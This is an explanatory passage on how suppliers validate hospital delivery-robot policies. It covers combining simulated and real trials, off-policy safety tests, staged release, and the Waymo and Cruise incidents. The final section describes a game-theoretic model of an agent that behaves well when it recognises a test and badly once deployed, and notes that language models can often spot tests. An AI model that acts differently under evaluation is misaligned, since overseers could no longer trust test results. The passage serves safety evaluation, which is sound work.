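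Suppliers have good reason to screen candidate policies in simulation. If a policy hits a simulated patient and an audit finds no simulation artifact, the supplier has grounds to reject it before it operates around people. Simulated tests are inexpensive, the better simulators rank policies well, and some of the faults they find also occur on hardware. A screen can be useful without estimating the violation rate accurately, but suppliers will start to ignore it if it raises too many false alarms.

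Supporters of wider use of simulation can point out that real tests are weak evidence too. Twenty trials on a real robot without a violation still leave an upper bound of 14% on the violation rate, and the hospital can't run thousands of dangerous encounters with patients. Simulators are also improving, and Zhou and colleagues showed that developers can trace an error to its cause and repair it. On this view, developers should measure the gap between simulated and real results and correct for it.

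How well simulated results predict real ones depends on whether the gap between them stays stable from one candidate policy to the next. Running more simulated trials can't show whether it does, because that reduces random error but leaves the simulator's own errors unchanged. Suppose the supplier finds in March that real violations are twice as common as simulated ones. If April's candidate drives faster and brakes later, its simulated results may depend much more on whether the simulator models friction correctly, and doubling the simulated violation rate could greatly underestimate the real one. The supplier therefore needs some real trials of each new candidate, which statistical methods can combine with the simulated ones.

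## How can real-world evidence be combined with simulated results?

Suppose the hospital's candidate completes 1,000 simulated trials without a violation, and the supplier can run only 50 trials on the real robot. The simulated upper bound of 0.30% on the violation rate doesn't apply to the hospital's real corridors, and 50 real trials are weak evidence on their own. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine the two kinds of evidence. The simplest is to add a safety margin to the simulated result.

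### A margin for the gap

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, calculate the same upper confidence bound as the gate does. They then add $g$, an assumed limit on how far the real failure rate could exceed the simulated one. If the hospital assumes that $g$ is 0.2 percentage points, its 1,000 clean trials give an upper bound of 0.30% + 0.20% = 0.50% on the real violation rate.

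If the gate's limit is 0.3%, this margin of 0.2 points means the supplier has to lower the simulated bound to 0.1%, which takes 2,995 trials without a failure instead of 998. If the assumed gap is 0.3 points or more, no number of simulated trials is enough.

Leaving the margin out makes the stated confidence wrong. A candidate with a violation rate of 0.2% in simulation and 0.4% in reality has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 simulated trials without a violation. When it does, the hospital calculates an upper bound of 0.30%, which is below the real rate. The bound should be wrong at most 5% of the time, but here it is wrong almost three times as often.

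Vincent and colleagues tested the margin on a simulated four-legged robot, creating a gap by changing how much its starting position varied. Whenever the actual gap was within the assumed one, the bound held at least as often as it should. Because all the experiments were simulated, they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how to choose $g$ for a real robot, which Vincent and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult.

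Real trials of the candidate policy could supply a value for $g$, but they would largely remove the need for the combined method. To show with 95% confidence that the gap is at most 0.2 points, the supplier needs about 1,500 paired trials in which the real robot never commits a violation that the simulator missed. If the candidate has no violations in simulation, it must therefore complete all 1,500 real trials without a violation. Those trials alone bound its real violation rate at 0.2%, which is tighter than the combined method's 0.50%. A value for $g$ is therefore useful mainly when it comes from elsewhere, such as paired trials of earlier policies, although the candidate's gap may differ from theirs.

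A single margin is also crude, because a simulator may be accurate on dry floors and wrong on wet ones. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the gap depend on the robot's state and the command it receives. They compare a simple mathematical model of a robot with a detailed simulator. From many starting states, they run the simulator repeatedly with each possible command, average the resulting next states, and measure how far this average is from the model's prediction. They then fit a function that lies above all the measured differences, with extra room for states they didn't sample and for errors in the averages. An engineer can use the simple model to design a controller that tolerates any disturbance up to the size of this function.

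The repeated runs matter because the simulator includes random effects such as sensor noise. An earlier version of the method ignored these effects, and a small wheeled robot using that version's controller collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs.

Despite the title, the comparison does not involve a real robot, and Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality. The function limits only the average next state, so a wheel that slips badly once in a thousand steps would hardly affect it. The hospital's supplier could repeat the procedure with the real robot in place of the simulator, which is practical for testing braking on different floors but not patients' reactions.

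### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

SureSim, a method from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measures the gap instead of assuming it. The supplier runs the policy in $n$ real scenarios, in simulated copies of those scenarios, and in $N$ further simulated scenarios. If $Y_i$ is the real score in scenario $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, the estimate of the real average is

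$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) + \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i$$

The second term is the average simulated score, and the first corrects it by the average difference in the paired trials.

For example, the hospital might want to know how often the candidate completes its deliveries. The candidate succeeds in 920 of 1,000 simulated scenarios, or 92%. The supplier picks 50 of these at random and repeats them on the real robot. In those 50, the candidate succeeds 47 times in simulation and 44 times in reality. The correction is (44 − 47)/50, or −6 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 86%.

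The gain in precision depends on whether the real and simulated failures occur in the same scenarios. If the three simulated failures are all among the six real ones, the outcomes differ in only three pairs of trials. The standard error (the typical size of the random error in the estimate) is then about 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 points for the 50 real trials alone. If the simulated failures all fall in scenarios where the real robot succeeded, the outcomes differ in nine pairs and the standard error rises to about 5.9 points. The supplier would then get a more precise estimate from the real trials alone, even though the success rates are the same in both cases.

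SureSim also gives a confidence interval, which is valid however inaccurate the simulator is, as long as the scenarios are drawn at random from the population the hospital cares about and the supplier chooses at random which of them to run on the real robot.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used about 120 real objects, each modelled in the simulator from a single photo, and over 2,100 additional simulated objects. They tested how well a policy trained only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate coped with the other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the width of the 90% interval for its average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. This saved over 25% of the hardware trials that an equally narrow interval would have needed without simulation. For a version of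 π0 trained further on seven objects, the saving was over 20%.

In a check with π0, adding simulated trials narrowed the interval at first, but it had stopped narrowing by about 5,000 additional trials, and going up to 50,000 made no real difference. The remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired results.

The benefit disappeared when the team left out one of π0's four starting positions. The correlation between paired scores fell from 0.59 to about −0.05, and none of SureSim's versions beat real trials alone. The omitted position was difficult in both simulation and reality, so the simulator could predict some of the failures. In the other three, the policy did well with most objects, and the simulator couldn't predict where it would do worse. A good candidate policy is likely to produce the same problem, because it leaves few failures to predict.

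One condition held only approximately in these tests, because the additional simulated objects came from a public collection and not from the same source as the real ones. The team did remove simulated objects that had no real counterpart in category or shape. A hospital could meet the condition more exactly by sampling all its scenarios from the same logs. It could then use SureSim to check whether a policy meets the gate's minimum success rate, since failures on that measure are common enough to compare.

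### Simulators that only guide the bets

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators in a way that can't bias the result. Its method is a betting test, like the one that lets a supplier check its results repeatedly. A bank of simulators sets the stakes, but only real outcomes change the capital.

The algorithm bets separately against each possible value of the real rate, such as 1%, 2% or 10%. Before each real trial, it averages the means and variances predicted by the simulators in the bank, using weights that start out equal. If the average prediction is 2%, it bets against 10% by betting that the trial will be clean. After the trial, it gives more weight to the simulators that best predicted the outcome. Once the capital from betting against a value reaches 20, the algorithm rules that value out. The remaining values form a 95% confidence interval,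 which Chen and Weng call a certificate.

If the true rate is 10%, the bets against 10% are fair whatever the simulators predict, because the algorithm places each bet before the outcome is known. If the simulators predict poorly, the interval is wider but still valid. The supplier can stop testing whenever the interval is narrow enough, and it doesn't need a simulated copy of each real scenario.

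Chen and Weng compared their intervals with those of nine other methods on synthetic data, a humanoid robot following joystick commands, recorded tests of a mobile robot arm, and a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum. Their intervals were 51.6% narrower on average, 32.26% narrower with 30 or fewer real samples, and about 10% narrower with ten or fewer. The 51.6% average excludes SureSim, which they could apply only to the humanoid, and two standard tests that lack a comparable guarantee.

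Much of this improvement seems to come from better betting rather than from information that simulation provided about the robot. The arm and the four-legged robot had no matching simulator, so Chen and Weng used banks of invented probability distributions not fitted to either robot. On the humanoid, three variants of a physics simulator did about as well overall as much larger invented banks, although they narrowed the interval faster at the start. Most of the measurements on physical robots were also of things that vary in every trial, such as tracking error, and a few trials reveal much more about those than about rare violations.

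### Testing the candidate on the incumbent's encounters

SureSim and the betting certificates both require real trials of the candidate policy, which could be dangerous. An older approach avoids these trials by estimating the candidate's real performance from encounters in which the incumbent policy was driving.

The supplier can estimate the candidate's violation rate from the incumbent's real-world logs if both policies choose their actions partly at random and the supplier knows the probabilities. Suppose that when a patient appears ahead, the incumbent keeps its speed 10% of the time, the candidate would do so 20% of the time, and both otherwise slow down. In 1,000 logged encounters, the incumbent slowed down 900 times without a violation and kept its speed 100 times with three violations. The candidate would keep its speed twice as often, so each violation gets a weight of 0.2/0.1 =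 2. The candidate's estimated violation rate is 3 × 2/1,000 = 0.6%, compared with 0.3% for the incumbent.

The patients in these logs actually faced a robot that kept its speed, which avoids one problem with replaying recorded paths in a simulator. But a real encounter involves many decisions, and their weights multiply. If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as the incumbent to take each of ten successive actions, the encounter has a weight of about 6. With 50 such actions, the weight is about 9,100, and one encounter can dominate the estimate.

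Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this reweighting into a safety test. They use a fifth of the logs to find a single candidate policy and the rest to test it, so the candidate can't overfit to the test data. It passes only if a 95% lower bound on its performance is at least as high as a chosen baseline. On a standard simulated problem of driving a car up a hill, the strictest version of the test needed 900 logged runs to approve an improvement, or 400 with a more careful search for the candidate. Versions that rely on statistical approximations needed fewer. On the same problem, the test wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, below the permitted 5%.

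Each test could approve a bad policy by mistake, so the risk grows with the number of tests. Thomas and colleagues originally put the chance of approving at least one bad policy, over any number of rounds, at no more than twice the error allowed per test. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to the number of rounds times that error. For twelve monthly tests at 5% each, the limit is 60% rather than 10%.

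The test also works poorly when a candidate policy differs greatly from the existing one. In a similar experiment in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), plain reweighting wasn't enough to approve such a candidate. An estimator that combines reweighting with a model's predictions did much better.

Tangri and Calliess, whose shrinking error budget appeared earlier, combine reweighting with a betting test. Their method, Dejavu, trains each candidate in simulation and tests it only on the incumbent's real encounters. If step $t$ of an encounter has cost $c_t$, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, Dejavu computes

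$$X = \sum_{t<H} \gamma^t \min(\rho_{0:t},\, \rho_{\max})\, c_t \qquad \text{with} \qquad \rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde{\pi}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Here $\tilde{\pi}(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the candidate's probability of taking action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the incumbent's. The weight $\rho_{0:t}$ is the product of the ratios $\tilde{\pi}(a_i \mid s_i) / \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ up to step $t$, so a cost's weight doesn't depend on later decisions. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. $H$ is the number of recorded steps.

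The cap $\rho_{\max}$ prevents a single encounter from dominating the estimate, but it can also make a dangerous candidate look safer because it can only lower the estimate. The supplier can check for this by averaging the weights. They should average 1, and a lower average after capping shows that the cap has reduced some of them. To keep the weights close to 1, Tangri and Calliess penalise the candidate during training for departing from the incumbent.

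The betting test gives an upper confidence bound $U$ on the average of $X$. Dejavu adopts the candidate if

$$U + c_{>H} \le \ell$$

where $\ell$ is the limit on the average cost and $c_{>H}$ is the largest cost that could arise after the recorded steps. If the candidate doesn't pass, the incumbent keeps running and adds encounters until the candidate passes, the data allowance runs out, or a pass becomes too unlikely. After a rejection, the next candidate starts with the encounters already collected. After an adoption, Dejavu discards them, because they came from a policy that is no longer in service.

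The error budget covers every update the robot will ever receive. With a total of 5%, the simple schedule described earlier leaves only 0.032% for the twelfth test. Dejavu uses recycling similar to that of Feng and colleagues, passing an adopted candidate's share on to the next test, so after eleven adoptions in a row the twelfth test would have about 2.9%. Dejavu also reserves part of the budget for tests that follow a rejection, and it fixes all these shares before collecting the encounters they apply to. The chance of ever adopting a policy above the limit then stays within the total budget, provided the first policy was safe.

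Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that has to reach goals without entering hazard zones, and a small grid representing a frozen lake with icy tiles. They ran each method with 20 random seeds and compared Dejavu with three alternatives:

- CPO, which trains directly in the production environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.
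- SPiDR, which trains in simulators with varied physics and adopts every policy without a test, stayed safe but earned less than Dejavu. It needed tuning for each environment.
- High-confidence policy improvement, the method of Thomas and colleagues, stayed safe but hardly improved the policy.

Dejavu stayed within its error budget on all three tasks. But the "production" environments were also simulations, which Tangri and Calliess paired with deliberately optimistic training simulators, so none of these results comes from a real robot. The data allowance was also large. For two of the tasks it was ten million steps, or about 278 hours of driving for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

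The guarantee depends on several conditions that a hospital may not meet. The policies must overlap, meaning that the incumbent sometimes takes any action the candidate might take. If the candidate would overtake a walking patient and the incumbent never does, the logs contain no such encounter and the estimate leaves out any harm from overtaking. Thomas and colleagues note that reweighting underestimates a policy's return when the two policies don't overlap. This error is cautious when estimating a reward but hides danger when estimating harm. Some recent policies also generate movements in a way that doesn't readily give a probability for each one.

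The candidate must not be trained on the encounters used to test it. The hospital's supplier breaks this rule every month because it retrains on the incumbent's latest logs. It would have to set some encounters aside for testing, as Thomas and colleagues do, or train only in simulation. The encounters must also be independent, and the hospital must not change while the supplier collects them. Tangri and Calliess list both conditions among the method's limitations, since many robots operate continuously in places that change.

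### What 50 clean trials can support

If the candidate also completes its 50 real trials without a violation, those trials alone give an upper bound of 5.8% on its real violation rate. Neither SureSim nor a betting certificate can use the 1,000 clean simulated trials to lower that bound.

In SureSim's formula, every simulated result $f_i$ is zero, so the estimate is the average of the 50 real results. In a betting certificate, the algorithm stakes everything on clean trials when the simulators are most favourable. For a possible failure rate $p$, its capital after 50 clean trials is $1/(1-p)^{50}$, which reaches 20 only if $p$ is at least 5.8%.

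A better formula for combining simulated and real results wouldn't make up for hazards the simulator leaves out. Suppose a robot has a perfect record in simulation but commits a violation in 5% of real encounters because of glass doors that the simulator doesn't include. It would still complete 50 real trials without a violation 7.7% of the time. Because 7.7% is more than 5%, a method with at most a 5% chance of error, whatever the simulator leaves out, can't rule out a 5% violation rate from these results.

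A lower bound requires either an assumption about the gap or more real data:

| Method | Evidence, all without violations | Lowest possible upper bound | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed gap of 0.2 points | 1,000 simulated trials | 0.50% | The real gap is no larger |
| SureSim or a betting certificate | 1,000 simulated and 50 real trials | 5.8% | The real scenarios are a random sample |
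| Dejavu with weights capped at 3 | 3,000 real encounters of the incumbent | 0.30% | The policies overlap and the cap removes nothing |

The last row assumes a single test at 95% confidence, with no discounting and at most one violation per encounter. The more cautious bets that Tangri and Calliess use would roughly double the bound to 0.6%. Dejavu does best among the methods that don't assume a gap because a month of ordinary service provides 3,000 encounters, compared with 50 from a supervised test.

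Simulation can help more with graded scores, such as how close the robot comes to people. If the simulator predicts these distances well, SureSim can estimate their real average from fewer hardware trials, but that average doesn't bound the rate of rare collisions.

### Introducing the candidate in stages

Before a full release, the supplier can gather real-world evidence about the candidate by starting with tests that expose nobody to it, then letting it drive under supervision, then releasing it in a limited area.

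In silent running, which developers of self-driving cars call shadow mode, the incumbent controls the robot while the candidate receives the same sensor data and computes what it would have done. This suits decisions that take a single step. When a visitor asks for the painkiller, the supplier can check whether the candidate would have opened the compartment and score that decision under the written criteria. If the candidate would wrongly open it in one request out of 500, a log of 1,000 requests has an 86% chance of revealing the fault. Silent running can also reveal software crashes, slow computation and objects that the candidate fails to recognise. But the supplier has to make sure that running a second policy on the robot's computer doesn't delay the incumbent's braking.

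The supplier learns much less about movement from silent running. If the candidate would have turned left and the incumbent turns right, all the later camera images come from a path the candidate wouldn't have taken. The supplier can't see how patients would have responded to the candidate, or whether it would have recovered from its mistake. Dejavu's weights partly solve this problem, and the supplier can calculate them from the same logs if it knows both policies' action probabilities.

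In supervised trials, the candidate policy controls a real robot while a person stands ready to stop it, as in the *HazardArena* experiments on a robot arm. The supplier of a delivery robot can use such trials to check its brakes on wet floors and its sensors near glass doors. A simulator can easily miss faults in these conditions that show up on the real robot within a few trials.

A supervisor can't prevent every collision. If the robot moves at 1 m/s and the supervisor takes a second to react, the robot travels a metre before braking and another half metre while it stops. At half the speed, the total is about 0.6 metres. Supervised trials should therefore start slowly, although slow trials don't show how the candidate behaves at full speed. An attentive supervisor can also make a bad policy look safe, so the supplier should count each intervention as a violation unless the recording shows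 that no violation would have occurred without it.

A limited release puts the candidate into ordinary service with few robots or in few places. Suppose a supplier with 100 robots installs the candidate on five of them for a week, and each has 100 encounters a day, for a total of 3,500. If none contains a violation and the encounters are independent, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.09%. If the true rate is 0.3%, the supplier should see around ten violations, compared with about 210 if it had updated the whole fleet. A hospital with one robot can limit the release to certain wards or hours, but a week without violations on a quiet ward is no evidence about how the candidate behaves in busier places, such as the corridor by the canteen.

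After the full release, monitoring can find faults that were too rare to show up in the earlier stages. The supplier can run the betting test in reverse, so that violations increase the capital, and return to the old policy when the capital reaches 20. With a limit of 0.3% and a true rate of 1%, detection takes roughly 600 encounters, or six days and six violations. With a true rate of 0.6%, it takes about 2,600 encounters, and by then the next candidate is almost due. Both figures assume stakes tuned to the true rate, so detection would be slower in practice. The hospital therefore needs a stricter rule for serious events, such as returning to the old policy after any contact with a patient. To detect smaller deteriorations, it can monitor near misses, which are more common than violations.

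Rollback, one of the release decisions in *RoboLineage*, works only if the supplier has kept everything the old policy needs, including its settings and the network's weights. The supplier also has to check that the old policy still suits the hospital. If the priority list changed after the update, rolling back would restore the old allocation rule along with the old driving behavior.

If a hospital retrains its robot policy every month, a week each of silent running, supervised trials and limited release leaves about a week of full service before the next candidate arrives. If each stage also wrongly rejects 10% of the good candidates it tests, only about 73% of good candidates reach full service. A hospital that wants evidence from all three stages would probably do better to retrain every three months.

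## Does passing the gate mean that the deployed robot is safe?

Suppose the hospital's candidate passes the gate, and the supplier concludes that the robot is safe to run. The trials showed only that one frozen policy did not break a set of written criteria in 1,000 simulated scenarios. To reach a conclusion about the robot in the corridors, the supplier has to assume six more things:

| Assumption | Evidence that could support it | How it could be false |
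|---|---|---|
| The criteria capture the harms that matter | Nurses, lawyers and patients review them, and the hospital compares them with its incident reports | The criteria don't count blocking a fire door |
| The batch represents the hospital | The supplier draws scenarios at random from recent logs and estimates how often new situations arise | Children visit at weekends, but the logs cover only weekdays |
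| Simulated behaviour carries over | Paired trials on the real robot | The real laser scanner can't detect a glass door |
| The hospital runs the system that the supplier tested | Matching hashes for the policy and its settings, and trials that include the people and software around it | A remote operator can override the policy |
| Conditions stay the same | Monitoring after release | The hospital opens a new ward |
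| The policy acts the same way under test as in service | The policy makes the same decisions on real recordings as on simulated copies of them | The policy is more cautious in scenes that look simulated |

If the supplier is 90% sure of each assumption and its doubts are unrelated, it can be only about 53% sure that all six hold. If any of them is false, passing the gate is no longer a good reason to call the robot safe, although the robot may still be safe.

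### Putting the assumptions into one formula

Some of these assumptions can be expressed as numbers. Divide the robot's real encounters into the kinds that the batch covers and the kinds that it doesn't. Let $s$ be the upper bound from the simulated trials, $g$ the most by which the real violation rate could exceed the simulated one in covered situations, $u$ the share of real encounters that the batch doesn't cover, and $c$ the violation rate in those. The real violation rate $r$ is then an average of the rates in the two groups, weighted by how common each group is:

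$$r \le (1-u)(s+g) + u\,c$$

The hospital's 1,000 clean trials give $s$ = 0.3%. Suppose that $g$ is 0.5 percentage points, $u$ is 1% and $c$ is 20%. Then

$$0.99 \times (0.3\% + 0.5\%) + 0.01 \times 20\% = 0.792\% + 0.2\% \approx 1\%$$

Ten such robots with 100 encounters each would have 1,000 a day, so the limit allows about ten violations a day. Someone who applied the simulated bound directly to deployment would expect at most three.

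Only the 0.3% comes from the gate. The 1% could come from an estimate of unseen situations based on the robot's logs, but the 0.5 points and the 20% are invented for this example. The true rate could be far below 1%, since each input is meant to be a worst case. If the supplier had separate evidence for $s$, $g$ and $u$, each at 95% confidence, it could be at least 85% confident in all three together, but it would still have to assume a value for $c$.

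Running more simulated trials reduces only one of the three contributions:

| Simulated trials, all clean | From the simulated bound | From the gap | From uncovered situations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.296% | 0.495% | 0.2% | 0.991% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.495% | 0.2% | 0.725% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.495% | 0.2% | 0.698% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.495% | 0.2% | 0.695% |

The gap contributes the most to the total in every row. Running a thousand times as many trials lowers the total by only 30%, and no number of trials can bring it below 0.695%. If the supplier could show that the gap was at most 0.25 points, 1,000 trials would give a total of 0.74%, nearly as low as the total from 10,000 trials with the original gap.

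The contribution from uncovered situations is the hardest to measure because the supplier has no scenarios for them. If every such encounter led to a violation, the total after 1,000 trials would rise from about 1% to 1.8%. It would rise by about the same amount if $c$ stayed at 20% but a new ward raised the uncovered share from 1% to 5%.

The formula leaves out some of the assumptions. If the criteria don't count blocked fire doors, $r$ doesn't include them. If the hospital runs different software from the supplier's, $s$ describes a different robot. The formula also requires the covered situations to be as common in the batch as in the hospital. A batch that deliberately includes a larger share of dangerous encounters doesn't meet this requirement unless the supplier reweights the results.

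### Why a failure is usually more informative

A pass supports a safety claim only if all six assumptions hold. But one recording of the robot driving into a simulated patient is enough to reject the candidate, provided that the encounter could really happen and the simulator didn't cause the collision.

Suppose half of all candidates are good and half are bad. The gate passes 95% of the good ones. It passes only 5% of bad candidates whose faults the simulator can show, but 95% of those whose faults it can't, such as driving into glass doors. If a third of the bad candidates have faults the simulator can't show, the gate passes 35% of bad candidates. About 27% of the candidates that pass are then bad, compared with 93% of those that fail, so a pass is weaker evidence that a candidate is good than a failure is that it's bad.

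A failure also leaves a recording that engineers can study. But if the simulator often produces violations of its own, like the physics engine that threw cans out of baskets, a failure means little until someone has checked the recording.

### Waymo and the school buses

Companies publish little about faults in delivery robots, so the best-documented cases come from self-driving cars. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In the United States, traffic must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and the bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm.

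In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because some of them had stopped for a school bus and then driven on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, attributes this to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove past it.

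The fault shows how an update to one part of a robot can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. It also shows why scenarios need to continue after the robot stops. A car with this fault would pass a trial that ended as soon as it stopped for the bus. The hospital's corridor scenarios could have the same weakness if they end when the robot stops for a patient, because the robot might then start moving again while the patient is still in front of it.

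Waymo put the release into wide use in mid-September. Its monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, and in October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, so the last cars received it eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Media reports had prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

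Waymo's recall report gives no details of how the company tested the August release. It says the fix followed "successful validation", but not whether that meant simulation, track tests or something else. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for every test and simulation related to the behaviour, along with the metrics and findings. The recall report does not show whether Waymo's earlier simulations lacked such encounters or included them and showed no fault.

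Violations continued after the fix. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that five of the 19 cases it had documented came after Waymo had written on 5 November about its software updates. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November, but that can't explain the later cases. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

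One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the board is still investigating.

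A simulation in which the remote assistant always answers correctly could not have revealed this problem. The system that carried passengers in Austin consisted of the car's software, the question it sent, the video the assistant saw and the assistant. NHTSA's request likewise defines the system to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to its operation. If a porter at a screen can tell the delivery robot that a corridor is clear, the hospital's supplier should include wrong answers in its test scenarios. If the robot requests help in 10% of encounters and the porter gives a wrong answer once in 200 requests, the robot will act on a wrong answer in 0.05% of encounters, or about 18 times a year.

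In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Neither count is enough to tell whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while about a year has passed since, and school districts have been watching more closely. The number of citations also depends on whether a camera or a police officer was there. A fair comparison requires violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update. In December 2025, NHTSA asked how often each vehicle had met a stopped bus, which would make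 that calculation possible.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers doesn't show whether the update worked. Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, one of them right behind the Waymo car. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks. That could be true even if the update failed, because school buses are a tiny part of driving. A hospital robot could similarly injure fewer people than the porters do and still keep breaking one rule.

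Waymo also restricted freeway driving after events around construction zones. It began a software update on 16 June 2026 and started to return to freeways on 25 June, according to its recall report to NHTSA. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways because some had entered active construction zones, and that Waymo filed two more recalls. One followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A batch could easily include an officer directing traffic in one scenario and a blocked view in another, but no scenario with both.

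### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She was seriously injured but survived.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that the car made, according to Exponent. It failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. Because of these errors, it drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

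In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, Cruise traced the defect to the collision detection subsystem, which could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still. According to NHTSA's closing investigation summary, this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car. NHTSA reported that 950 vehicles had the affected software.

Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, since a stopped car can cause another collision. The behaviour that injured the woman would pass a test with the criterion "clears the road after a collision", unless the criterion had an exception for a person under the car. These findings don't establish whether Cruise had simulated such a situation before the crash, or what a simulation would have shown.

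The hospital's gate has a related weakness, because it counts any touch as a violation. The supplier might end each trial at the first contact, but even if it doesn't, a candidate that passes has never touched anyone in the batch. The gate therefore provides no evidence about what the robot does after a collision. A robot that knocks a patient down may cause a bruise if it stops but break a hip if it keeps pushing. The supplier needs some scenarios that begin with a person already on the floor against the robot's bumper.

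A hospital that relies on monitoring to catch what the gate missed also has to rely on the supplier to report it. After the Cruise crash, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise's summary, the department's reasons included the company's failure to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days after the suspension. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher, based his analysis of the crash on Exponent's technical report and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, much of which deals with who knew what and whom they told. To avoid depending on the supplier's account, the hospital should receive the robot's incident recordings directly.

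### Could the policy behave differently under test?

Everything so far assumes that the policy makes decisions the same way in testing as in service. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which this assumption matters. In the paper's "simulation problems", a developer may first run an agent in simulation, possibly several times, and deploys it only if it acts well every time. If the agent acts badly in simulation, the game ends and the agent gets nothing. The agent can't tell simulation from reality or remember whether it has already been tested, so it has to use the same strategy in both.

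In their simplest example, the agent gets 10 points for acting badly once deployed and only 1 point for acting well. In their version, chance decides how many tests there are, but the calculation is easier if the developer always runs exactly $n$. If the agent acts well with probability $x$ each time, it passes all the tests with probability $x^n$, and its expected score is

$$x^n\,[\,x + 10(1-x)\,] = x^n(10 - 9x)$$

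An agent that always acts badly scores zero, because nobody deploys it. The score is highest at $x = 10n/(9(n+1))$, or at $x = 1$ if that value is above 1. The agent does best by acting well 56% of the time with one test, 74% with two, and 89% with four. With nine or more tests, it does best by always acting well, even though it would prefer not to.

Testing therefore deters bad behavior in agents that adapt to it, as in this calculation, and screens out agents that act badly regardless. An agent that prefers to act well passes every test, while one that acts badly 10% of the time regardless of the tests has a 39% chance of passing nine of them and a 0.5% chance of passing 50.

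Both effects disappear if the agent can recognise a simulation. It then acts well in every test and badly afterwards, and scores 10 points however many tests the developer runs. Tewolde and colleagues give Volkswagen as a real example. Engineers had deliberately programmed some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and change how the engine ran, which became a scandal in 2015.

In a more elaborate version of the game, with several kinds of scenario, an agent may act well in one kind so that it can act badly in another after deployment. Suppose a batch contains no canteen scenarios. An agent whose goal was to misbehave only in the canteen could behave well in all 1,000 trials without giving up that goal or having to detect that the trials were simulated.

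Tewolde and colleagues used these games to compare algorithms for finding good strategies, not to test robots or any other deployed system. Nothing suggests that a policy trained to copy good deliveries has preferences about whether the hospital adopts it. It also seems that no one has published an example of a robot policy that recognised a simulated test and behaved better because of it.

The information needed to recognise a test is often available, though. The policies that Zhang, Sha and colleagues tested clearly reacted to how the simulated images looked, since their simulated results matched their real-world results much less closely without colour matching. Large language models, which some robots use as planners, can often recognise that a conversation is a test.

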